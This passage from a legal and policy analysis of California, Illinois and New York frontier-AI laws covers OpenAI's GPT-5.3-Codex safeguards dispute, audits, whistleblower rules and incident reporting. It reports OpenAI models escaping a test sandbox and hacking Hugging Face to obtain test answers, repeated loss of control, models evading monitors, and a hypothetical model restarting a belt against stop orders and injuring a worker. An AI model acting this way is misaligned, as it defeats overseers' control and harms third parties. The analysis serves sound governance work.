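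Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic had already split its promises in the same way. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which has accused several developers of breaking their commitments. In Gallagher's account, Anthropic published a thin Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. In February 2026 it dropped that policy's central commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

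Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But his account shows why it matters who signs off on a launch, because the person who finds that a model has crossed a threshold may delay a product the rest of the company is waiting to sell.

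Precise promises are easier to check. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular test. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% on that test. Outsiders could see the problem without access to the company, although xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

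Google's framework leaves more room for argument. In it, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Google updated its Deep Think mode in February 2026. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson first said that the earlier model's evaluations applied, and later added that Google had carried out more. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers this kind of answer, in which a press officer addresses whether the company followed its own framework.

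### The GPT-5.3-Codex launch

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and carries out long computing tasks, on February 5, 2026. Chief executive Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", Fortune (2026) reported that day. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company applied the High rating as a precaution. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out, because the model had passed all three sets of hacking tests, including 12 of 15 simulated network attacks.

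The *Preparedness Framework* calls for two kinds of safeguard at this rating, in addition to security controls. The first protects against misuse by customers, and OpenAI described these measures at length. The second protects against misalignment, where the model works against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or disabling the software that monitors it. The framework requires misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", so the later dispute was mostly about how OpenAI's own staff used the model.

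Late in the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous and could be read as requiring misalignment safeguards for any internal deployment of a High-rated model. It said it had meant to require them only when high hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. It also said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy.

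The Midas Project then accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. Nolan reported the accusation on February 10, along with OpenAI's reply that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". A spokesperson said the model had gone through the full testing and governance process and that, based on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, it had not shown long-range autonomy.

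Critics rejected the claim that the wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that OpenAI was calling its criteria unclear "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan or update it before the release". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. It also said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the launch. Two outside commentators, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, also found the wording clear, according to Gallagher.

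The relevant passages are short enough to compare.

| Passage | What it provides | Which side it helps |
|---|---|---|
| *Preparedness Framework*, safeguards for High hacking ability | Misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment" | Critics, because it has no condition about autonomy |
| *Preparedness Framework*, risks of High hacking ability | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that can bypass controls could undermine OpenAI's other safety work | OpenAI, because it explains what the safeguards are for |
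| *Preparedness Framework*, entry on long-range autonomy | A misalignment safeguards report if the model is High or Critical in any tracked category | Mostly critics, because it already covers a model with both abilities |
| System card, note on wording | Misalignment safeguards only when both abilities occur together | OpenAI, though it published the note with the launch |

The critics' reading fits the text better. OpenAI took the phrase "in conjunction with" from the column that describes risks and applied it to the column that lists safeguards. If the safeguards depended on autonomy, the line requiring them for hacking ability would add little, because the entry on long-range autonomy already covers a model that has both. OpenAI's reading still plausibly describes what the drafters intended, because a safeguard usually addresses a risk, and the only misalignment risk described in the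 hacking row involves autonomy.

The two readings are also closer in practice than the argument suggested. An appendix to the *Preparedness Framework* says that one of several ways to satisfy the misalignment requirement is to show that the model cannot act autonomously. So even if the critics are right, OpenAI could have met the requirement with good evidence on autonomy. The remaining difference is that the critics' reading requires OpenAI to show that the model cannot act autonomously, while OpenAI's reading requires nothing until someone shows that it can.

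OpenAI's evidence on long-range autonomy was thin. The company acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests of this ability and relied on substitutes. Its own hacking results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress over tens of hours of analysis. However, the model solved none of the challenges in one outside test of planning multi-stage attacks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, noted that the model's growing skill at sabotage might reduce confidence in arguments that it was incapable of causing harm. OpenAI had treated uncertainty about hacking ability, but not about autonomy, as a reason for caution.

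OpenAI had been monitoring its internal models for five months, but the monitoring took place after the models had acted, so it could not stop them. OpenAI conceded that this would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report described in its framework. Yet the system card's introduction says that the High rating was "activating the associated safeguards". The qualification appears much later, so a press officer who copied that line into a launch post could have missed it.

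None of this proves that OpenAI broke the law. A prosecutor would first have to establish which document was OpenAI's framework under SB 53 in February, since the one OpenAI now designates came out in May. The *Preparedness Framework* also gives no figure for "large-scale" internal use, so a judge would have to interpret an unclear promise. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but they are reluctant to punish anyone under a rule that gave no fair warning. OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that it lacked fair warning, because it wrote the rule.

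SB 53's good-faith exception might not help OpenAI much either. It protects statements, so it could cover a spokesperson who sincerely believed the company had complied, but it doesn't apply to the duty to comply with the framework.

California has announced no enforcement, as far as coverage of the dispute shows. The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Five months later, Nolan (2026) revisited the dispute in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* without mentioning any action by the state. The state could still be investigating privately.

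By then OpenAI faced a similar question about the Critical level. Two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, reportedly working on their own for days, and Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. These were different models from February's, so the intrusion doesn't show that the earlier model had the same abilities. Calvin and others thought that at least one of the new models met the Critical definition, which would have required OpenAI to halt that model's development. Johnston agreed but pointed out that the definition's reference to exploits "of all severity levels" was also unclear. OpenAI didn't say whether the models qualified.

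OpenAI had promised in February to clarify its wording in a later version. In August it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a kind of training by trial and error, while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new *Preparedness Framework*, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI announced that it had rated a model as Critical for the first time.

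### Illinois's annual audit

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute took place almost entirely in public documents, and nobody outside OpenAI could inspect the records behind them. Illinois will give that kind of access to an independent auditor. Each large frontier developer must hire one every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

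The Illinois General Assembly set conditions on who can audit a developer. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking and copying.

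The Illinois statute requires an audit of a developer's compliance with a whole section of the Act, which includes the rules on transparency reports and redactions and the ban on misleading safety statements. Two early commentaries describe the audit more narrowly, as a check on whether the developer follows its framework. An auditor who follows the statute's wording has a reason to ask for advertisements, sales presentations and press statements about catastrophic risk, and to compare them with test results. Marketing departments may therefore need to prepare for these audits.

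The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviation, and recommend improvements. The report must also include a detailed assessment of internal controls. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the Act doesn't define "internal controls". The Act specifies only that the assessment must cover how the developer designates and empowers senior staff to carry out the requirements. The wording extends to work by employees and contractors, so it could reach an outsourced support center.

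Financial auditors usually ask whether an internal control is well designed and whether staff performed it all year, and they rely on records made at the time. For a frontier AI framework, the personnel department would have the training lists, purchasing the contracts with outside testers, support the tickets, and the board's staff the minutes. To check whether a safety officer is "empowered", an auditor might ask for the officer's job description and budget, and for an example of a launch that the officer delayed.

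A department that did the work but kept no record will have difficulty proving it. Levi and colleagues, who are lawyers, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires an audit. A trial could reveal missing records in 2027, when they would be much easier to fix than in 2028.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General. DLA Piper found no explicit right for the state to see the full version. Legislators seem to have thought officials might obtain it anyway, since they exempted unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

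The penalty clause covers a developer that fails to have the audit done, fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework. A bad audit isn't a violation in itself, but an auditor's list of deviations would be a useful starting point for the Attorney General.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, while technology trade groups, including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. The trade groups argued that the audit requirement was premature because certified auditors, audit methods and agreed safety standards did not yet exist. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare and that the law will help create the missing expertise.

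The more serious weakness is that Illinois lets a company write the standard for its own audit. The auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework, which may be undemanding. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights warns that nobody can meaningfully audit a promise that a company "may" consult outside experts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses almost the same wording. Gallagher says Anthropic would probably pass an audit of its compliance framework because the company designed the framework to be easy to meet.

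Gallagher also reports that Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, defended flexible rules by arguing that the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. That is a good reason to keep technical tests out of a statute, but it doesn't justify vague promises about management. A developer can name the person who approves a launch, and say what that person must read first, however quickly its models improve.

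### One promise an auditor could test

Larkfield, the imaginary developer that released the Tern model, could turn a promise about launches into an internal control like this.

| Part of the control | Larkfield's version |
|---|---|
| Promise in the framework | "We will not release a frontier model until our safety committee has reviewed the results of every required test." |
| Owner | The release manager in the product department, with a named deputy. Both can block customers' access to a model. |
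| Record | A form with the date of each test and the committee's decision, plus the system log of when the first outside customer gained access. |
| Auditor's test | List the year's releases from billing records and launch posts, find the form for each one, and check that every test and the committee's decision came before the first access. |

The auditor starts with billing records and launch posts because the committee's files would contain no trace of a model that Larkfield had released without telling the committee. The finance department would still have invoiced customers for that model, and the marketing department would have announced it.

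In Tern's case, the form would show that staff finished the cybersecurity test two days late. The auditor would have to decide whether that was a material deviation and, if so, explain it in the report. Anyone on the marketing team who read the form before the launch would have known not to write that Larkfield had completed every step of its framework.

The control works only if the release manager can use it. If the chief executive can overrule the manager by phone without leaving a record, a completed form will prove very little. Larkfield should allow overrides only in writing, with the reason and the approver's name.

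Some developers may create more of these records for their own purposes. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company was still working on a framework for this. If it adopts one, auditors would have evidence from training as well as from the launch.

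### California's rules for AI auditors

California dropped audits from SB 53 in 2025 but has since started to regulate AI auditors. On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organizations to verify AI systems, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). AB 1405 requires a state agency to set up a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit". CIO Dive reports that the register will come with standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

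Senator Jerry McNerney, SB 813's sponsor, presented it as a step toward assessing AI's most serious dangers. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, published by his office, quotes him as saying that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to take the lead. The descriptions of the two laws cover who may audit and by what criteria, but they don't mention a duty for developers to hire an auditor. Illinois therefore still appears to be the only one of the three states that requires frontier developers to hire one.

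Both California laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. That definition seems broad enough to affect downstream firms. SB 53 doesn't cover a company that uses a rented model to screen job applicants, but from 2029 that company may need a registered auditor if it commissions an audit of whether the tool complies with California law. The first Illinois audits will take place a year before California's register has to exist, so a frontier developer that wants one firm to do the audits in both states will have to guess which firms will qualify in California.

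The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. It argued that California was creating its own auditing and standards regime while national and international standards were still developing, which could fragment the rules further. The objection has some force, because Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", California will have its own criteria, and a draft federal bill would have the national government license verification organizations as well, according to DLA Piper. An auditor could need several approvals to inspect the same records.

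Waiting for an agreed standard also has a drawback, because Illinois's deadline applies with or without one. Ziosi and others argue in a Carnegie Endowment report that California needs a stronger system for evaluating AI if it is to verify developers' claims. OpenAI supported both bills and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements.

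## Whistleblower rules and the employees they protect

Where the law doesn't require an audit like Illinois's, regulators mostly depend on employees to tell them that a company has skipped a test or misdescribed a result. In California, SB 53 protects some of those employees from retaliation through a new chapter of the Labor Code (sections 1107 to 1107.2). The chapter probably leaves out most marketing, sales and support staff, although an older California law covers much of what they might want to report.

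### Who counts as a covered employee

California's SB 53 defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It is unclear how many people that includes. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), offers two readings. The broad one would include anyone with some responsibility for information security, because a theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident. The narrow one would include only the safety team, or only those of its members who work on catastrophic risk. The table below gives estimates of where some common jobs would fall.

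| Job | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher who tests models for weapons or hacking ability | Almost certainly | Assessing these risks is the job. |
| Security engineer who guards model weights | Probably | Stolen weights can lead to a critical safety incident. |
| Investigator who enforces the usage policy | Arguable | Some misuse could end in catastrophe, but most is ordinary fraud or spam. |
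| Support agent | Arguable | It may depend on whether the company has made the agent responsible for passing on warnings. |
| Press officer, marketer or salesperson | Probably not | They describe the risk but don't manage it. |
| Payroll clerk | No | The job has no connection with these incidents. |
| Freelancer, outside tester or auditor | No | They are not employees. |

The definition of a covered employee is based on the employee's responsibilities, so the outcome of a case could depend on a job description. If support agents must recognize and escalate signs of a critical safety incident under a developer's incident plan, they have a decent claim to be covered.

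Early drafts of SB 53 also protected contractors, board members and corporate officers, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Legislators narrowed the definition of who was protected in early September 2025, days before the final vote. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that removing contractors left auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) without protection. Staff at an outsourced support center are also unprotected. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one developer might persuade a court that they are an employee. The Labor Code also covers only people employed under California law, so a press officer in a London office may have no claim.

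### Protected reports and remedies

California's SB 53 protects covered employees who report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's own rules, such as the requirement that developers follow their own frameworks. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" the report is true, so an employee who makes a reasonable mistake is still protected.

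To be protected, a report must also go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Covered employees may also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The list doesn't include journalists or social media followers. Luskin (2025) noted in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that it may not include members of Congress either, because the law doesn't define "federal authority".

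An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and must show that their report probably contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This rule helps employees because companies rarely record that they fired someone for complaining. A judge can issue a temporary order against the retaliation, which stays in force during an appeal. When deciding whether to issue one, the judge must consider whether refusing would deter other employees from speaking up. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

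The law is less clear about compensation. Luskin objects that it doesn't spell out back pay or damages. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's alert to employers, advises that covered employees may seek damages. Remedies under other California laws are still available. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, and SB 53's $1 million penalty doesn't directly apply to retaliation. But a large developer that retaliates after promising in its framework not to might owe the larger penalty for violating its framework.

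### A press officer and a false claim

Suppose a press officer at Larkfield, the imaginary developer, is about to send out the claim that independent experts "confirmed that Tern cannot help anyone build a biological weapon". The officer checks the system card, sees that Tern gave the testers some useful help, and objects. The head of communications says to send it anyway.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter probably doesn't cover the officer, but section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, still applies. It bars employers in every industry from punishing an employee for reporting a suspected violation of law to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with power to investigate. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so Larkfield would break the law by publishing the claim, and the officer could report it. The Institute for Law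 & AI reaches the same conclusion about misleading safety statements in general.

But the claim is not yet public, so a court might decide that the officer's objection disclosed no violation. Section 1102.5 also forbids an employer to punish an employee for refusing to take part in something that would break the law, so the officer's safest course is to refuse in writing and give the reason. That message would also make it hard for Larkfield to argue later that it published the claim in good faith.

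| What the press officer does | Does California law protect them? |
|---|---|
| Refuses to send the false claim | Yes, under section 1102.5 |
| Objects to a manager before publication | Probably, though no violation has happened yet |
| Reports the published claim to the Attorney General | Yes, under section 1102.5 |
| Tells the Attorney General that Tern is dangerous, although Larkfield has broken no law | Probably not, because only covered employees have this protection |
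| Gives the story to a reporter | Probably not |

The officer must reasonably believe that the claim is unlawful, and the system card makes it easy to show that this belief is reasonable. The burden of proof in court would be much the same as for a safety researcher. The California Supreme Court confirmed this standard in *Lawson v. PPG* (2022), brought by a paint salesman who said he lost his job after objecting to a scheme to mis-tint slow-selling paint.

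If the false claim were about teenagers' safety, SB 53's ban would not apply. Section 1102.5 probably still would, because false advertising breaks other California laws. This general law therefore covers most of what SB 53 leaves out for a press officer, whose most likely complaint is that the company is saying something untrue. It gives much less protection to a support agent who thinks a model is dangerous but can't identify a broken rule.

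### Notices, contracts and the anonymous channel

Every frontier developer has to tell covered employees about their rights. It can display a notice in the workplace at all times, as long as new and remote staff receive an equivalent. Or it can send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure they acknowledge it. Either way, the personnel department has to know who is covered. Sending the notice to everyone would be simpler, and the notice could also explain section 1102.5 to the rest of the staff.

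The legal department needs to review both old and new contracts and policies, because a developer may not enter into or enforce one that prevents a protected report. Severance terms deserve particular attention. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

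SB 53 does not specifically prohibit taking back a former employee's equity. But a contract that cancelled someone's shares for reporting to the Attorney General would be hard to defend, since the threat would deter most people. A blanket confidentiality clause would be similarly hard to defend unless it exempted protected reports. Greenberg Traurig also advises developers to check their contracts with service providers and to carefully review any disciplinary action against a covered employee.

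Large frontier developers must also set up a "reasonable" internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. Every month, the company must update the person who made the report on the investigation and on what it has done in response. It therefore needs a way to reply to someone whose name it doesn't know, such as a web form that issues a case number and password.

The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with those whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. If a report accuses the chief executive, the staff who prepare board papers will need to make a separate set for the other officers and directors.

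The law doesn't specify who should run the channel. The Institute for Law & AI warns that employees may not trust one run by company lawyers, whose duty is to the company. It also expects developers could often work out who sent a report, particularly if few people have access, and the law doesn't explicitly forbid them to try. Opening the channel to all staff, as OpenAI already does for suspected violations of its *Preparedness Framework*, would make senders harder to identify and allow the press officer to use it.

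Employees may use the anonymous channel if they believe their report in good faith, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they also have reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported worry could use the channel correctly and still lose a retaliation claim if the company identified them.

### Illinois and New York

From January 2027, Illinois will require large frontier developers to run an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates and quarterly summaries for officers and directors. Covered employees will also be able to call the state Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline. California already requires all of the channel's features, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes the channel as going beyond California's approach. A developer could probably use one system for both states.

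New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. The version the legislature passed in 2025 did protect employees and contractors, according to the California committee's analysis. Staff in New York now rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" even if nobody has broken a law.

That general law is broader than California's frontier chapter in several ways. The Institute for Law & AI notes that it covers contractors and serious danger to even one person. A press officer in New York who reasonably believes that a model is dangerous can report it without belonging to a safety team or estimating whether the model might kill more than 50 people. The lack of a whistleblower chapter in New York's AI law therefore leaves employees there less exposed than a comparison of the three AI laws would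 suggest. They still lack a required anonymous channel and the updates that come with it.

### The dispute over the narrow definition

Whistleblower advocates supported early drafts of SB 53 but disliked the final version. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, told the San Francisco Public Press that the narrower scope threatened transparency in an industry with little regulation. Luskin argues that people in any role at an AI company may see misconduct and need a safe way to report it. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the newspaper he couldn't recall the details of the late amendments.

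A covered employee can report a skipped safety test even if it has harmed nobody, because the list of critical safety incidents determines which employees are covered and doesn't limit what they may report. The San Francisco Public Press therefore overstates the restriction in reporting that the law generally protects employees only after someone has been hurt, except when they predict a catastrophe. The law also requires only reasonable cause to believe, which is much less than proof. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy overstated the burden when she said a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause, though an employee may still struggle to judge whether a danger threatens more than 50 people.

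Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the limits. He said that if too many people had these protections, more might use them unfairly against companies, and that developers had legitimate worries about trade secrets. The Institute for Law & AI, which is otherwise critical, sees another advantage in the definition because the people who work on these risks are likely to make better-informed reports.

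The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association told legislators that California didn't need a special whistleblower chapter because existing law already protected employees who reported illegal conduct. The business groups also wanted a clear rule and considered "specific and substantial danger" too subjective, especially in research, where experts often disagree about what is risky.

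The business groups were right that section 1102.5 already provides much of the protection, which weakens the claim that most staff have none. But it doesn't cover reports of dangers that are still legal, and with a new technology these may be the most important dangers. The trade-secret argument is also weaker than it sounds, because the chapter protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, but not to newspapers, and California exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law. A support agent's report to the Attorney General about a danger would therefore reveal far less than a report to a newspaper.

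### The OpenAI dismissals and the federal bills

There are no official figures yet on how many employees used California's new protections in 2026. The Attorney General must publish anonymized totals of covered employees' reports every year, starting in January 2027.

The most prominent dispute of the year was at OpenAI. In October, three researchers whom the company had recently fired said it had punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI disputed this and said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information. The researchers said the dismissals would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026).

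Safety researchers are the employees most likely to be covered, but SB 53 would protect these three only if they made a protected report to a protected recipient. The law protects a covered employee who gives confidential test results to the Attorney General to show that the company broke its framework, but it doesn't explicitly protect one who gives them to a journalist. If a protected report contributed to a dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired the person for mishandling information anyway.

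An earlier dismissal shows why the subject of a complaint matters. In January, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Harm to individual children does not count as a catastrophic risk, so even a covered employee who reported it would usually have to identify a broken law to be protected.

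Twenty House Democrats have since asked OpenAI's Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers, as Constantin (2026) reported on October 31 in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. State attorneys general investigating the Hugging Face intrusion have also demanded that OpenAI's staff face no retaliation.

Congress has several proposals for a national rule. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill with nearly identical protections that would also cover contractors. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act also has whistleblower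 provisions.

In August, Sayidali and colleagues thought the defense bill was the idea's best chance of a vote. They also praised the proposals for barring contracts that force employees to take future disputes to private arbitration, where the public may never hear of them. Under Grassley's standard, a support agent or press officer could report a dangerous model to the government without first working out whether it was illegal or whether their department was covered.

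## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and the duty to report incidents

Employees can choose whether to report a danger, but frontier developers must report any of the four kinds of event that the state laws list as critical safety incidents. California's reporting duty, set by SB 53, had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's computers, but the law didn't require OpenAI to report the intrusion.

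### What happened

Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models, disclosed on July 16, 2026 that an AI agent had breached some of its systems. It didn't yet know whose model was responsible (Willison, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) reported that the breach was by several of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that it never meant to release. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability internally, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models got out of the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

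Accounts conflict on how OpenAI learned of the intrusion. OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", but acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion by the time the two teams made contact. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging in the Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI itself claims to have learned of its loss of control days later, from Hugging Face.

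These accounts might be compatible if OpenAI's staff noticed something odd but didn't understand it until Hugging Face contacted the company. The difference would matter under a reporting law, because its deadlines depend on what a developer knew and when.

### Why SB 53 didn't apply

| Kind of critical safety incident | The July intrusion | Did it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, and death or injury results | The models were looking for test answers, and no account mentions an injury | No |
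| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | An unsupervised cyberattack is the right type of conduct, but the known harm was far too small | No |
| Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its models, but apparently nobody was hurt | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The models got around OpenAI's controls, but perhaps not by deceiving OpenAI | Arguable |

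The second kind requires harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk. SB 53 counts intangible property, so stolen data could contribute to the $1 billion threshold for property damage. But nothing OpenAI has disclosed suggests a loss near that amount.

California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but an episode counts as the third kind of incident only if it killed or injured someone.

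The fourth kind of incident comes closest to fitting. The models must have used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer", and breaking through a barrier isn't obviously deception. The definition also excludes behavior during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". That exclusion applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and only to tests meant to provoke deception of the developer. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability, and nobody had asked them to leave the test environment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exclusion when it reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the type of safety test OpenAI was running.

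The argument that there was no duty to report the hack therefore depends mostly on the word "deceptive". According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state concluded that the hack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI could still have filed a report voluntarily. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

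One of the models was unreleased, but that made no difference because SB 53 covers a developer's internal use of its models. The state's incident form must include a question about internal use.

The reporting rules in New York and Illinois cover the same four kinds of incident, so they probably wouldn't require a report of a similar intrusion in 2027 either, even with a shorter deadline.

### No right for the injured company to be told

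Even if the intrusion had qualified, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, not Hugging Face. The office may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it has no duty to inform the victim. The reporting section, reproduced by CounselStack, also exempts incident reports from public records requests. From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly summary, but the information in it must be anonymized and aggregated, so a victim might not recognize its own incident.

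OpenAI's models also got into four accounts on other services during the same episode. OpenAI promised to notify the owners directly, which SB 53 didn't require either.

KQED contrasts this with California's data-breach law, which requires hacked companies to disclose a breach. If an AI agent steals customers' personal data from a company, the company may have to tell those customers, but SB 53 doesn't require the agent's developer to tell the company.

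The victim can't sue under the frontier AI laws either. IRMI, which publishes insurance guidance, notes that New York's act doesn't give private parties a right to sue, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reported the same about Illinois's bill before the governor signed it. Hugging Face could still try an ordinary negligence claim. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets some hacking victims sue, but it generally requires intentional access. A court would have to decide whose intention counts when a model acts on its own.

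### When the deadlines start

California gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes this as a duty to report only incidents that have definitely happened. A developer that is still investigating can therefore argue that its 15 days haven't begun.

That argument is much weaker in New York. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) starts the 72 hours either when it is determined that an incident occurred or upon "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it did. The section doesn't specify which trigger controls if they fall on different days. The earlier one is the safer assumption, since the reasonable-belief test would otherwise have little effect. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test.

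The 24-hour notice of imminent death or serious injury goes to an authority suited to the emergency, such as the police or a public safety agency. A company may have to call the police two days before its ordinary report is due.

The ordinary report can be short. California and New York require their forms to cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Developers can amend a report later, so they can file on time before finishing their investigation.

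All these deadlines depend on what the developer knows. This creates a perverse incentive, because a company with poor monitoring may learn of an incident late and so have longer to report it. California alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped the test environment. If the New York rule had applied to such an event, New York could have argued that those signs were enough for a reasonable belief. It would be harder to call a missed sign a discovery under California's wording.

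The frontier AI framework partly makes up for this, because a large developer has to follow its own published process for identifying incidents.

### A warning on a Friday evening

Suppose a warehouse company uses Tern, the model made by the imaginary developer Larkfield, to run its conveyor belts. On Friday, January 8, 2027, the company emails Larkfield's support desk to report that Tern restarted a belt after staff twice ordered it to stop, and that a worker has a broken arm.

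| Time | Event | 72-hour deadline if Larkfield "learned" then |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 6:40 p.m. | The email reaches the support inbox | Monday, 6:40 p.m. |
| Friday, 7:15 p.m. | A support agent reads it, files it as a bug and goes home | Monday, 7:15 p.m. |
| Saturday, 10:00 a.m. | The customer sends logs showing that Tern received both orders, but nobody opens them | Tuesday, 10:00 a.m. |
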